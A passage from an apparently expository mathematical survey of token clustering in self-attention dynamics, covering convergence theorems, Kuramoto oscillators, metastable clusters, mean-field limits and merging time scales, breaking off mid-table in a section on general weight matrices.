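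Geshkovski and colleagues did not know of this result when they first wrote about transformers, and they proved convergence only for $\beta$ below a constant divided by $n$ or above a constant times $n^2$. *Synchronization on circles and spheres with nonlinear interactions* (Criscitiello, Rebjock and colleagues, 2024) then showed that the older theorem covers every positive $\beta$, and gave a short proof.

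### Why the tokens come to rest

Under USA, the velocity of each token is $n$ times the gradient of the energy $E_\beta$ with respect to that token. The energy therefore rises at the rate

$$\frac{dE_\beta}{dt}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\dot x_i\|^2.$$

Under SA, the rate is $\frac1{n^2}\sum_iZ_i\|\dot x_i\|^2$, where $Z_i$ is the softmax denominator. Both expressions are positive unless every token is at rest. In the example of three tokens on a circle with $\beta=1$, the energy starts at 0.79 and initially rises at 0.16 per unit of time under USA. It reaches its maximum, $e/2\approx1.36$, when all three tokens are at the same point.

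Since the energy has a maximum, it cannot keep rising at a steady rate, so the tokens have to slow down. This doesn't yet prove that they settle, because for some smooth energies a point that always climbs can circle forever, more and more slowly, without approaching any one position.

A theorem published by Stanisław Łojasiewicz in 1963 excludes this for analytic functions, those that equal their own Taylor series around every point. The interaction energy is analytic. Near any stationary configuration $X^*$, where the gradient is zero, Łojasiewicz's inequality gives constants $c>0$ and $a>1$ with

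$$|E_\beta(X)-E_\beta(X^*)|\le c\,\|\nabla E_\beta(X)\|^{a}.$$

The inequality prevents the gradient from becoming too small while there is still energy to gain. Let $g$ be the energy still to be gained. As the tokens move, $g$ falls by $\|\nabla E_\beta\|$ per unit of distance, which is at least $(g/c)^{1/a}$. The distance they still have to travel is therefore at most

$$\int_0^{g}\Bigl(\frac{c}{s}\Bigr)^{1/a}ds,$$

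and this integral is finite because $1/a<1$. A path of finite length ends at a definite point, so the tokens converge to a stationary configuration.

### An escape from every other resting position

Many stationary configurations have more than one cluster. For instance, tokens spaced evenly around the equator of an ordinary sphere do not move, because the pulls on each token cancel. The proof has to show that every such configuration is unstable.

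Criscitiello and colleagues do this by pushing all tokens toward the same randomly chosen direction $\gamma$. If the tokens form a ring around the equator, pushing them toward the north pole moves the ring upward and shrinks it, which brings the tokens closer together.

For the general case, consider two tokens with cosine $c$. Let each move along a great circle with initial velocity $v_i=\mathbf P_{x_i}^{\perp}\gamma$, the part of $\gamma$ tangent to the sphere at that token. The second derivative of their cosine is then

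$$2\langle v_i,v_j\rangle-\bigl(\|v_i\|^2+\|v_j\|^2\bigr)c.$$

If the coordinates of $\gamma$ are independent standard normal variables, then $\langle v_i,v_j\rangle$ averages $d-2+c^2$ and $\|v_i\|^2$ averages $d-1$. The average second derivative of the cosine is therefore $2(1-c)(d-2-c)$.

At a stationary configuration, the first-order change in energy is zero, so the second-order change decides. The exponential function is convex, which can only add to this change. Averaged over $\gamma$, it is at least

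$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}e^{\beta c_{ij}}(1-c_{ij})(d-2-c_{ij}),$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between tokens $i$ and $j$. If $d\ge3$, every pair of distinct tokens contributes a positive amount. The average is then positive unless all tokens coincide, and at least one direction must do as well as the average. Moving the tokens in that direction raises the energy, so the configuration is a saddle, not a local maximum.

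A saddle can still attract a few starting positions, just as a ball rolled exactly along a ridge can come to rest on a mountain pass. The centre-stable manifold theorem shows that these positions lie on countably many surfaces of lower dimension, which have zero volume. Markdahl and colleagues point out that stationary configurations are never isolated, because rotating all tokens together turns one into another. This rules out several standard tools for studying stability, but the centre-stable manifold theorem still applies.

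The same proof covers SA and USA. The two models differ only in how they measure distance, and Criscitiello and colleagues observe that this difference doesn't change which configurations are stationary or which of those have an escape direction.

The proof uses only the fact that the exponential is increasing and convex. If $e^{\beta c}/\beta$ is replaced by $c^3+c/10$, which is increasing but not convex, four tokens at the corners of a regular tetrahedron can remain apart indefinitely, even though every pair attracts. The theorem also holds when each token interacts with only some of the others, provided the interactions are mutual and connect all tokens, directly or through other tokens.

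### The circle and coupled oscillators

On a circle ($d=2$), a pair's contribution becomes $-c(1-c)e^{\beta c}$. This is negative for distinct tokens less than 90° apart, so the averaging argument fails. Geometrically, it fails because a ring of tokens around a circle has no pole to shrink toward.

A token on the circle is described by a single angle $\theta_i$, and USA becomes

$$\dot\theta_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^ne^{\beta\cos(\theta_j-\theta_i)}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i).$$

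At $\beta=0$, this is a case of the model that Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced in 1975 to explain how oscillators synchronise:

$$\dot\theta_i=\omega_i+\frac Kn\sum_{j=1}^n\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i).$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the natural frequency of oscillator $i$ and $K$ is the coupling strength. Oscillators with different frequencies do not synchronise when $K$ is small, and only some do when $K$ is just above a critical value. Tokens in SA and USA correspond to oscillators with identical frequencies, so no difference in frequency drives them apart. Mathematicians had already proved that such oscillators synchronise from almost all starting positions.

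A positive $\beta$ shortens the range of the attraction. The pull between two tokens grows with the angle between them up to an angle $\tau$ and weakens beyond it. This angle is 90° at $\beta=0$, 39° at $\beta=2$ and 25° at $\beta=5$, and for large $\beta$ it is about $1/\sqrt\beta$ radians.

Short-range attraction can keep tokens apart on a circle. Criscitiello and colleagues constructed an increasing, convex interaction under which five or more randomly placed tokens have a positive chance of never converging to one point. Two tokens attract each other with nearly constant strength if the cosine of the angle between them is above a threshold, and hardly at all if it is below. Tokens spaced evenly around the circle then interact mainly with their neighbours, and small disturbances die out. A proof that tokens on a circle converge under the exponential interaction therefore has to use more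 than convexity.

Geshkovski and colleagues used the angle $\tau$ to treat large $\beta$. In a stable configuration, each group of coinciding tokens must have another token within $\tau$, since otherwise a small displacement would grow. If $n\tau<\pi$, these links between neighbours confine all $n$ tokens to a half circle, where the outermost token can be at rest only if all tokens coincide. The condition $n\tau<\pi$ requires $\beta$ to be at least of order $n^2$. Criscitiello and colleagues proved synchronisation for $\beta\le1$ by another method. For 32 tokens, the two results left the range of $\beta$ from 1 to about 104 unproven.

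Polyanskiy, Rigollet and Yao (2025), in *Synchronization of mean-field models on the circle*, closed the gap. Let $f(x)=e^{\beta\cos x}\sin x$, so that the sum $\chi(x)=\sum_jf(x-\theta_j)$ measures the pull at angle $x$. In a stable stationary configuration, $\chi$ is zero at every token and its slope there is at least $f'(0)$. Between two neighbouring clusters it has to fall and rise again, and this requires a certain amount of bending. Adding up the bending around the circle leads to a contradiction whenever

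$$\tau\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\bigl(f'''(x),0\bigr)\,dx\le4\Bigl(1+\frac{\tau}{2\pi}\Bigr)f'(0).$$

For Kuramoto's interaction, $f(x)=\sin x$, the left side is $\pi$ and the right side is 5. The required bending and the available bending both grow in proportion to the number of tokens $n$, so the condition on $\beta$ no longer depends on $n$.

With a slightly sharper version of this criterion, Polyanskiy and colleagues proved that both SA and USA synchronise from almost every start for all $\beta\ge-0.16$. At negative $\beta$, tokens still attract one another but attend most to those least like themselves. Below $-2/3$, synchronisation can fail because three equal groups of tokens 120° apart are then stable. Evaluating the criterion numerically suggests that tokens still synchronise down to about $-0.25$, leaving the range between $-2/3$ and $-0.25$ undecided.

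### Tokens that start in one hemisphere

None of these proofs gives a general convergence rate, because the tokens may stay near saddle points for an unknown time. A rate is known if all the tokens start in one open hemisphere, meaning that some direction $w$ has a positive inner product with every token.

Take the token $x_i$ that is farthest from $w$, so that $\langle x_i,w\rangle$ is the smallest of these inner products. It changes at the rate

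$$\sum_ja_{ij}\bigl(\langle x_j,w\rangle-\langle x_i,x_j\rangle\langle x_i,w\rangle\bigr),$$

where $a_{ij}>0$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. No term is negative, because $\langle x_j,w\rangle\ge\langle x_i,w\rangle$ and a cosine is at most 1. The farthest token can therefore never move away from $w$, so all tokens stay in the hemisphere, and the movement stops only when they coincide.

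Geshkovski and colleagues use this argument to prove exponential convergence for both SA and USA in every dimension from two up. Once all tokens are within 60° of their final position $x^*$, the largest value of $1-\langle x_i,x^*\rangle$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t/(2ne^{2\beta})}$. The guarantee is weak. For 32 tokens, it ensures a decrease by a factor of $e$ only within about 470 units of time at $\beta=1$, and within about 1.4 million at $\beta=5$. The proof, like the one for masked attention, bounds every weight below by the smallest possible one.

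If the dimension $d$ is at least the number of tokens $n$, random tokens meet the hemisphere condition with probability one. The vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are then linearly independent, so some $w$ satisfies $\langle w,x_i\rangle=1$ for every $i$. Rescaling $w$ to length one gives the required direction.

With more tokens than dimensions, the hemisphere condition holds only with some probability, which J. G. Wendel calculated in 1962:

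$$2^{-(n-1)}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

This probability equals the chance of fewer than $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin, and it is one half when $n=2d$. For 32 tokens in dimension 8, it is 0.17%. In dimension 768, it is practically 1 for 1,024 tokens and practically 0 for 2,048.

The condition can be easier to meet for real token vectors because they are not uniformly random. If every pair of tokens has a non-negative cosine, the sum of the tokens has a positive inner product with each of them and can serve as $w$. The BERT and ALBERT embeddings that Wu and colleagues checked have this property, so they start in one hemisphere however many there are.

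### An exact solution for equal angles

The bounds give little information about how long clustering takes. The equiangular model gives an exact answer in the special case where every pair of tokens starts with the same cosine $\rho\ge0$. SA treats all the tokens alike, so the cosines remain equal, and one equation describes the whole system.

By symmetry, the cosine of tokens $i$ and $k$ changes at the rate $2\langle\dot x_i,x_k\rangle$. Token $i$ gives every other token the same weight,

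$$A=\frac{e^{\beta\rho}}{e^\beta+(n-1)e^{\beta\rho}}.$$

Its attention to itself has no effect on its direction. Its attention to token $k$ contributes $A(1-\rho^2)$ to $\langle\dot x_i,x_k\rangle$, and its attention to each of the remaining $n-2$ tokens contributes $A(\rho-\rho^2)$. Adding these and doubling gives

$$\dot\rho=\frac{2e^{\beta\rho}(1-\rho)\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}{e^\beta+(n-1)e^{\beta\rho}}.$$

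For USA, the denominator is $n$.

At $\beta=0$, the two models agree and the equation has a simple solution. Separating the variables shows that the logarithm of $\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)/(1-\rho)$ grows at the constant rate 2. If the tokens start at right angles to one another, so that $\rho(0)=0$, the result is

$$\rho(t)=\frac{e^{2t}-1}{e^{2t}+n-1}.$$

With $n=32$ tokens, the cosine reaches 0.5 at $t=1.75$ and 0.99 at $t=4.03$. The time to reach 0.5 is $\tfrac12\log(n+1)$, so it grows slowly with the number of tokens and is 3.47 for 1,024 tokens.

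Inverse temperature has a much larger effect. The table gives the corresponding times for 32 tokens under SA, computed by numerical integration of the equation for positive $\beta$.

| β | Time to cosine 0.5 | Time to cosine 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 4.03 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 10 | about 445 | about 448 |

At $\beta=10$, the tokens barely move for almost all of the time they take to cluster. A token at right angles to the others gives 99.86% of its attention to itself, so the cosine between tokens initially grows by only $2/(e^\beta+n-1)$ per unit of time, or 0.00009. Once the tokens are close, $1-\rho$ falls like $e^{-2t}$ under SA for any $\beta$, and like $e^{-2e^\beta t}$ under USA.

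### Random tokens in many dimensions

Independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other, so the equiangular solution should describe them approximately. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors typically has size $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.35 for $d=8$, 0.09 for $d=128$ and 0.03 for $d=1{,}024$.

Geshkovski and colleagues prove that if the dimension $d$ is large enough, all cosines stay close to $\rho(t)$ at all times with probability at least $1-2n^2d^{-1/64}$. For 32 tokens, this bound is positive only if $d$ exceeds about $10^{212}$, so the theorem confirms the limit but guarantees nothing for any dimension that a real network could have.

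In their simulations, which are more informative, they ran SA on 32 tokens from 1,024 random starting configurations on the sphere and recorded how often a pair of tokens had a cosine of at least 0.999. A plot of this frequency against time and $\beta$ shows a boundary between the region where tokens have merged and the region where they have not. Rigollet reproduces the plots for dimensions 8, 128 and 1,024. The boundary sharpens as the dimension rises and comes to match the equiangular prediction, which is a time of 5.19 at $\beta=0$.

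In low dimensions, the plots also show a broad region where only some pairs of tokens have merged. Geshkovski and colleagues found that tokens in this region form several clusters, which can last a long time before they join. The equiangular model cannot produce such states because it keeps all pairs equally far apart.

### Infinitely many tokens

Two steps of the finite-token proof fail in the mean-field limit. One uses Łojasiewicz's inequality, and *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple counterexample. It places a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the mass at one point and the remaining $\varepsilon$ at the opposite point. This distribution is stationary for every $\varepsilon$, and its energy varies continuously with $\varepsilon$. Stationary distributions with slightly different energies therefore exist arbitrarily close to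 a single cluster, which the inequality would forbid. This cannot happen with $n$ tokens, because each cluster has a mass of at least $1/n$. The other step uses the centre-stable manifold theorem, which has no suitable counterpart in the mean-field limit.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless prove convergence for USA in every dimension from two upward, under three conditions. The starting distribution must have a density whose square has a finite integral, which excludes clusters of positive mass at a point. Its mean must not be zero, since the uniform distribution, for example, never changes. And $|\beta|$ must lie below a bound $\beta_0$ that depends on the starting distribution. The distribution $\mu_t$ then approaches a single point $x_\infty$ exponentially fast:

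$$W_2(\mu_t,\delta_{x_\infty})\le C_0e^{-t/100}\quad\text{for }t>T_0.$$

Here $\delta_{x_\infty}$ has all its mass at $x_\infty$, and $W_2$ is the root-mean-square distance the mass must still move to reach $x_\infty$. The constants $C_0$ and $T_0$ also depend on the initial distribution.

The proof treats small $\beta$ as a perturbation of the case $\beta=0$, in which every token moves toward the mean direction and the mean vector grows steadily longer. At positive $\beta$ the mean vector can shrink for a while, but Chen and colleagues show that for small $\beta$ its length still increases almost monotonically, while the mass on the far side of the sphere decreases exponentially. Once nearly all the mass has gathered in a small cap, a stronger inequality applies. If all the mass lies within such a cap, it converges under USA at a rate of at least $e^\beta/20$, regardless of the number of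 tokens. At $\beta=1$, the cap extends about 3° from its centre.

According to Chen and colleagues, this is the first explicit rate for attention dynamics from such general starting positions. The rate of $1/100$ is probably far from sharp, since in the equiangular model at $\beta=0$ the distance between tokens eventually falls like $e^{-t}$.

Some limit on $\beta$ is necessary. In a second example, Chen and colleagues take $\beta=100$ on the circle and place one third of the mass in a narrow, symmetric lump around angle 0 and two thirds in a similar lump around $\pi$. The density is smooth and its mean is not zero, but each lump contracts to its own centre, so the distribution ends as two opposite clusters.

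This is consistent with the theorem of Polyanskiy and colleagues that finitely many tokens on the circle almost always meet, because the example depends on exact symmetry, which a random sample of $n$ tokens from the same density does not have. The sampled tokens form two clusters at an angle of $\pi-\delta$, very slightly off opposite. The clusters attract each other, and $\delta$ grows at the rate $e^{-100}$, so they meet after a time of order $10^{43}$. A finite sample with perfect symmetry would stay in two clusters forever, but such samples are among the theorem's exceptions, which have zero volume.

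The number of clusters therefore depends on whether time or the number of tokens goes to infinity first. A fixed number of tokens almost always ends in one cluster given unlimited time, but at any fixed time, a large enough sample follows the continuous distribution and has two clusters. The continuous example is also sensitive to small changes, because moving one lump by a few hundredths of a radian puts all the mass in an open half circle, where it eventually merges.

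### What infinite time means for a finite network

The equiangular model also gives a rough idea of how many layers the tokens take to converge. Suppose 32 tokens start at right angles to one another and pass through full attention layers with identity matrices, residual connections and rescaling to length one. At $\beta=0$, the cosine between any two tokens is 0.09, 0.32, 0.66, 0.89, 0.97 and 0.99 after layers one to six. At $\beta=10$, it is still about 0.001 after 24 layers and takes roughly 900 layers to reach 0.5.

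The infinite-time theorem gives the same result in both cases, but a network with 24 layers would have lost nearly all differences between its tokens in one case and almost none in the other. The theorem cannot determine which case a given network resembles, because that depends on the inverse temperature $\beta$, the starting positions and how far each layer moves the tokens. For finitely many tokens at positive $\beta$, there is no explicit convergence rate that covers general starting positions.

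The theorem establishes that attention with identity matrices has no stable arrangement of several clusters, at any depth or positive $\beta$. If a network's tokens start at random positions and remain distinct at its last layer, the only explanation within the model is that the network is too shallow for them to have converged. Any other explanation must involve something SA leaves out, such as other weight matrices or feed-forward layers.

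## How long several clusters last before they merge

In SA, several clusters can survive to the last layer only if they merge slowly enough, which they do when the inverse temperature $\beta$ is large. Tokens that start close together quickly form clusters, which then hardly move for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. Mathematicians call such a long-lived but temporary state metastable.

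*Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five random tokens on the circle at $\beta=4$. By time 9 the tokens had essentially merged into two groups, which stayed near their positions until about time 356 and later merged.

The softmax weights explain the delay. Suppose the tokens form two equal clusters whose directions have cosine $c$. Each token gives the other cluster a share

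$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(1-c)}}$$

of its attention. The rest goes to its own cluster and does not move it. If the clusters are at right angles and $\beta=10$, then $s$ is 0.0045%, and each cluster moves by only 0.000045 radians per unit of time.

### The metastability theorem

The theorem of Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues assumes that the tokens start in small, well-separated caps on the sphere. A cap consists of all points whose cosine with its centre is at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon<1/16$. Let $\alpha$ be the largest cosine between points in two different caps, after enlarging every cap by doubling $\varepsilon$. The start must satisfy

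$$1-\alpha>8\varepsilon+\frac1\beta\log\frac{2n^2}{\varepsilon},$$

with a margin that does not vanish as $\beta$ grows. The caps therefore have to be small compared with the gaps between them, and $\beta$ has to be large enough for the number of tokens $n$. There are then two times, $T_1<T_2$, with

$$T_1\le 2ne^{8\varepsilon\beta}+en\lambda\frac{\beta^2}{\beta-1},\qquad T_2\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{n}e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}.$$

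No token leaves its enlarged cap before $T_2$. Between $T_1$ and $T_2$, the squared distance between any two tokens in the same cap is at most $2e^{-\lambda\beta}$, where $\lambda$ is a positive number somewhat below $1-\alpha$.

For 32 tokens in caps with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and centres at right angles, $\alpha$ is 0.39 and the condition requires $\beta$ to exceed about 23. At $\beta=30$, the tokens in each cap are within 0.025 of one another by time 1,400, and they stay in their caps until at least time 28,000.

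The lower bound on $T_2$ comes from following the token farthest from its cap's centre. Other tokens in the same cap cannot push it outward, for the same reason that tokens in a common hemisphere stay there. At most $ne^{-(1-\alpha)\beta}$ of its attention goes to tokens in other caps, so its cosine with the centre falls no faster than this. The token cannot leave the enlarged cap until that cosine has fallen by $\varepsilon$.

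Inside a cap, the distances between tokens eventually shrink exponentially at a constant rate, so they reach order $e^{-\lambda\beta/2}$ in a time proportional to $\beta$. The bound on $T_1$ grows linearly with $\beta$ only if $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $1/\beta$. For wider caps, the bound's first term grows exponentially, which Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues attribute to coarse estimates.

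The same bounds hold for a version of USA with an extra factor $e^{-\beta}$ in its velocity. Without that factor, both times are shorter by a factor of $e^\beta$, but their ratio is the same. The paper also proves a version for infinitely many tokens, but its bound on the time to gather is as long as the guaranteed lifetime.

### Which starting positions qualify

Tokens that already form tight groups satisfy the condition. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues prove that random tokens scattered narrowly around a few well-separated centres satisfy it with high probability.

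Uniformly random tokens also satisfy the theorem's condition if the dimension is much larger than their number, but then every cap contains only one token. In this case, the theorem describes tokens that stay near their starting points without forming groups. This is the long wait in the equiangular model at $\beta=10$.

On the circle, by contrast, many random tokens leave no empty gaps. A heuristic calculation in the paper indicates that the chance of a separated start falls exponentially with $n$. Simulations still show long-lived clusters from random starts that are not separated, so the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues suspect that the right condition concerns the initial energy, but leave the question open.

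### Flat stretches in the energy

The interaction energy also helps explain why clusters take a long time to merge. Dividing it by its maximum gives the average of $e^{-\beta(1-\cos\theta_{ij})}$ over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between tokens $i$ and $j$. When clusters are far apart, this average is close to the sum of the squares of each cluster's share of the tokens. Two equal clusters that are far apart therefore have about half the maximum energy, almost regardless of the angle between them.

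| Angle between two equal clusters | Energy relative to maximum, β = 10 |
|---|---|
| 180° | 50.000% |
| 90° | 50.002% |
| 60° | 50.3% |
| 25° | 69.6% |
| 0° | 100% |

There is almost no slope between 180° and 90°, but no barrier or local optimum holds the clusters apart. They approach each other from the beginning and speed up as the slope becomes steeper. In many metastable states in physics, by contrast, a system sits at a local optimum until random noise pushes it out.

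In 2007, Otto and Reznikoff turned this picture into a general theorem about gradient flows. Suppose the energy has slope at most a small number $\delta$ along some set of configurations and is steep around this set. A trajectory then reaches the set's neighbourhood in a time of order $\log(1/\delta)$ and stays nearby for a time of order $1/\delta$. If $\delta$ is exponentially small in $\beta$, the time to reach the neighbourhood is proportional to $\beta$ and the time spent there is exponential in $\beta$. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues verify the conditions for narrow groups of tokens on the circle and expect the argument to extend to higher dimensions.

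With many clusters, the energy should stay level until two merge, then jump. If the two contain fractions $p$ and $q$ of the tokens, the relative energy rises by $2pq$. For example, if five tokens join one growing cluster one at a time, the relative energy goes through the values 0.20, 0.28, 0.44, 0.68 and 1. Speeding up time during the waits between merges turns the graph of energy against time into a staircase.

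The proof of this staircase covers only a modified USA on the circle, in the limit of large $\beta$, where two tokens fuse as soon as they are closer than $1/\sqrt{\beta\log\beta}$ radians. The tokens must start in a half circle, with each one closer to the first token than to any later one. The unmodified equations are harder to handle because a merger can break the separation between caps that the next step of the proof requires.

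### The closest pair merges first

Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, state the merging law for any dimension. They start with equal clusters, identity matrices and a unique closest pair. If $c$ is the current cosine between the clusters in this pair, they merge on a time scale of

$$e^{\beta(1-c)}.$$

In the limit of large $\beta$, the two clusters in the pair move toward each other along the great circle that joins them, while all other clusters stay still. Rigollet writes the law with the initial cosine in the exponent, but the time scale has to depend on the current cosine because the attraction strengthens as the clusters approach.

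At $\beta=10$ the scale is about 150 units of time for a cosine of 0.5, and about 22,000 for a cosine of 0. These numbers describe the initial speed, but the clusters accelerate and so meet sooner. Integrating SA for two equal clusters gives 14 units of time to reach a cosine of 0.99 from 0.5, and about 1,130 from 0. In the first 14 units, a pair that starts at right angles turns by less than a tenth of a degree.

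The result holds until just before the first merger. Applying it again after each merger would predict a sequence of mergers, each between the closest remaining pair, but nobody has proved that the argument can continue through a merger for the unmodified equations.

### Before the merging: alignment and heat

Bruno and colleagues describe three phases, and clusters merge in the last, which they call the pairing phase. During the first two, a smooth distribution of tokens could turn into clusters when $\beta$ is large.

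The length of the alignment phase does not grow with $\beta$. Each token $x$ attends almost entirely to the direction with the highest score, which is the direction of $K^\top Qx$. The resulting attention output is proportional to $VK^\top Qx$, so each token follows its own linear rule, nearly independently of the others. The tokens collapse toward the subspace associated with the eigenvalues of $VK^\top Q$ that have the largest real part. In a simulation with 10,000 tokens on the ordinary sphere, $\beta=30$ and a single leading eigenvalue, they gathered at two opposite points. With identity matrices, this subspace is the whole space, so nothing happens in this phase.

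The heat phase takes a time of order $\beta$. A token now attends to a neighbourhood about $1/\sqrt\beta$ wide and moves toward its denser side. If the tokens have density $\mu$, the velocity is approximately $\nabla\log\mu/\beta$, and the continuity equation becomes

$$\partial_t\mu=-\frac1\beta\Delta\mu.$$

The token distribution follows the heat equation run backwards, so its peaks sharpen into clusters instead of smoothing out. If the value matrix is minus the identity, the sign of the equation changes and the tokens spread out.

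The three results do not yet form one proof. Bruno and colleagues prove the alignment phase for invertible matrices and a smooth starting density that is positive everywhere. For the heat phase, they assume that the tokens already lie in the subspace, where the matrices must act like multiples of the identity. They show that a smooth solution of the heat equation, if it exists, nearly satisfies the attention equation. This does not prove that the tokens stay close to that solution, because the reversed heat equation magnifies fine irregularities extremely fast. For the pairing phase, they assume that the clusters have already formed.

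Approximating finitely many tokens by a density adds another restriction. Bruno and colleagues let $\beta$ grow with the number of tokens $n$, as some recent language models do, but it must grow slowly. Their error bound covers an exponentially long phase only if $\beta$ grows no faster than about $\log\log n$, which is 2.6 for a million tokens.

### How many clusters form

SA closely resembles mean-shift clustering, an older method of data analysis. Mean-shift places a small Gaussian bump on every data point, adds up the bumps to estimate the density, and moves each point uphill to the nearest peak. Points that reach the same peak form a cluster. A variant, blurring mean-shift, recomputes the density from the moved points at every step.

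On the sphere, blurring mean-shift with bumps of width $1/\sqrt\beta$ is SA, apart from a constant factor in time. The gradient of the logarithm of the estimated density at $x_i$ is

$$\nabla\log\sum_{j=1}^ne^{-\frac\beta2\|x_i-x_j\|^2}=\beta\,\mathbf P_{x_i}^{\perp}\Bigl(\frac1{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^ne^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}x_j\Bigr),$$

which is $\beta$ times the velocity in SA. Rigollet therefore takes the number of peaks in the initial density estimate as a prediction of the number of clusters. For points drawn from a Gaussian distribution on a line, he reports that the expected number is of order $\sqrt{\beta\log\beta}$. This holds as $n$ grows, provided that $\beta$ lies between $n^c$ and $n^{2-c}$ for some small fixed $c>0$. The prediction is heuristic, since the peaks can shift or merge as the tokens move.

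A second estimate starts from tokens spread almost uniformly around the circle and asks which small ripple in their density grows fastest. Under SA, a ripple with $k$ waves grows at the rate

$$\frac{k^2I_k(\beta)}{\beta I_0(\beta)}\approx\frac{k^2}{\beta}e^{-k^2/(2\beta)},$$

where $I_k$ is a modified Bessel function. The reversed heat equation has only the factor $k^2/\beta$ and so amplifies ever finer ripples without limit. The exponential factor stops this because attention averages over waves shorter than its own range. The maximum is near $k=\sqrt{2\beta}$, which gives four or five waves at $\beta=10$ and about 14 at $\beta=100$. The fastest ripple grows at a rate of about 0.7, almost independently of $\beta$, so the pattern appears quickly.

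In *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024), Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi use this approach to predict equally spaced clusters, one for each wave. They assume the last step, that a visible ripple develops into separate clusters. Their simulations support this assumption, as does the fact that a distribution with $k$-fold symmetry keeps that symmetry.

The two estimates differ by a factor of $\sqrt{\log\beta}$ and assume different starting distributions. According to Rigollet, simulations on the circle agree with the first estimate up to logarithmic factors, so they cannot distinguish between the two. Neither calculation covers tokens in hundreds of dimensions.

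### Clusters that become permanent

Gao, Yang and Chen (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*. In their model, families of states with several clusters are stable fixed points in the limit of infinitely many tokens.

Their tokens have length $\sqrt d$, and the scores are inner products divided by $\sqrt d$ and multiplied by a fixed number $b$. (They call this number $\beta$.) On the unit sphere, this corresponds to an inverse temperature of

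$$\beta=b\sqrt d.$$

They let the dimension grow with the number of tokens, usually with $d=n$, so the inverse temperature grows like $\sqrt n$. Consider a cluster of $m$ tokens whose cosine with every other cluster is at most $1-\Delta$. The attention its tokens send outside, divided by the attention they keep inside, is at most

$$\frac{n-m}{m-1}\,e^{-b\sqrt d\,\Delta}.$$

The number of outside tokens grows like $n$, but the exponential shrinks much faster. For pairs of tokens at right angles to all other pairs, with $b=1$, the bound is 2% at $n=d=64$ and about $10^{-11}$ at $n=d=1{,}024$. In the limit, the clusters stop interacting.

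For finite $n$ the attraction remains, and clusters can still merge. Gao and colleagues estimate that small clusters last on the order of $e^{b\sqrt n\,\Delta}/(\gamma n)$ layers, where $\gamma$ is the weight of the attention output in each update. This formula has the same exponential form as the merging law, with $b\sqrt n$ in place of $\beta$. Their simulations with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens follow it.

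The result is compatible with the single-cluster theorem because that theorem fixes $n$ and $\beta$ and lets time go to infinity, while Gao and colleagues let $n$ go to infinity first, with an inverse temperature that grows with it. A higher dimension alone would not make the clusters permanent. If $\beta$ on the unit sphere stayed fixed, the exponential factor would no longer shrink, and the bound for small clusters would grow with $n$.

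Gao and colleagues also forbid tokens to attend to themselves, which affects how clusters form. In SA at such high inverse temperatures, a random token in many dimensions attends almost only to itself and stays put. If it can't attend to itself, it moves toward other tokens, usually the most similar ones. Starting from random tokens, Gao and colleagues observed a single cluster at small $b$, one large cluster among many small ones at intermediate $b$, and only small clusters at large $b$. They identified these regimes through simulations and physical scaling arguments and did not prove them.

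### Can metastability explain useful transformers?

Rigollet considers states with several clusters desirable because a network that preserves them can represent far more than one that maps every input to a single point. On this view, the single-cluster theorem is not a problem for real transformers because their last layer comes long before the last clusters merge. Whether the last layer comes that early depends on the inverse temperature and the network's depth.

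Two equal clusters separated by an angle $\theta$ move closer together in each full attention layer with identity matrices, a residual connection and rescaling to length one. The layer multiplies $\tan(\theta/2)$ by $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of attention each cluster gives to the other. The table shows how many layers it takes for $\cos\theta$ to reach 0.99.

| β | Layers from 60° apart | Layers from 90° apart |
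|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 38 |
| 10 | 29 | about 2,260 |
| 20 | about 1,600 | about 24 million |

A network with 24 layers would merge both pairs at $\beta=1$ and keep both apart at $\beta=10$. At $\beta=5$ it would merge only the closer pair, and this selective grouping makes metastability attractive as an explanation. Because the merging time depends exponentially on $\beta$, a modest change in $\beta$ can determine whether a pair merges. Trained networks have no single $\beta$, since their query and key matrices differ between layers and heads.

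This explanation also works only if several clusters form. Random tokens in high dimension do not form them under SA because, as in the equiangular model, they either hardly move or all merge. Metastability can account for several clusters in a deep network if the input vectors already contain groups of similar tokens, or if the tokens occupy only a few dimensions.

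## Theorems for general weight matrices and causal attention

When the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, multiple clusters are temporary. Other matrices can make them permanent or keep the tokens moving forever. Most of the theorems below still assume that every layer uses the same weights. In nearly all of them, the value matrix $V$ has the greatest influence on where the tokens end up.

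### Leaders on a line

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied attention with a residual connection but no normalisation:

$$\dot x_i=\sum_{j=1}^nP_{ij}Vx_j,$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the softmax weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ at $\beta=1$.

Suppose each token is a single number and $Q=K=V=1$. Three tokens start at −1, 0.5 and 2, and each layer adds to each token its attention output.

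| Start | Weights on the three tokens, layer 1 | Position after layer 1 | Weights on the three tokens, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.786, 0.175, 0.039 | −1.62 | 0.995, 0.005, 0.000 |
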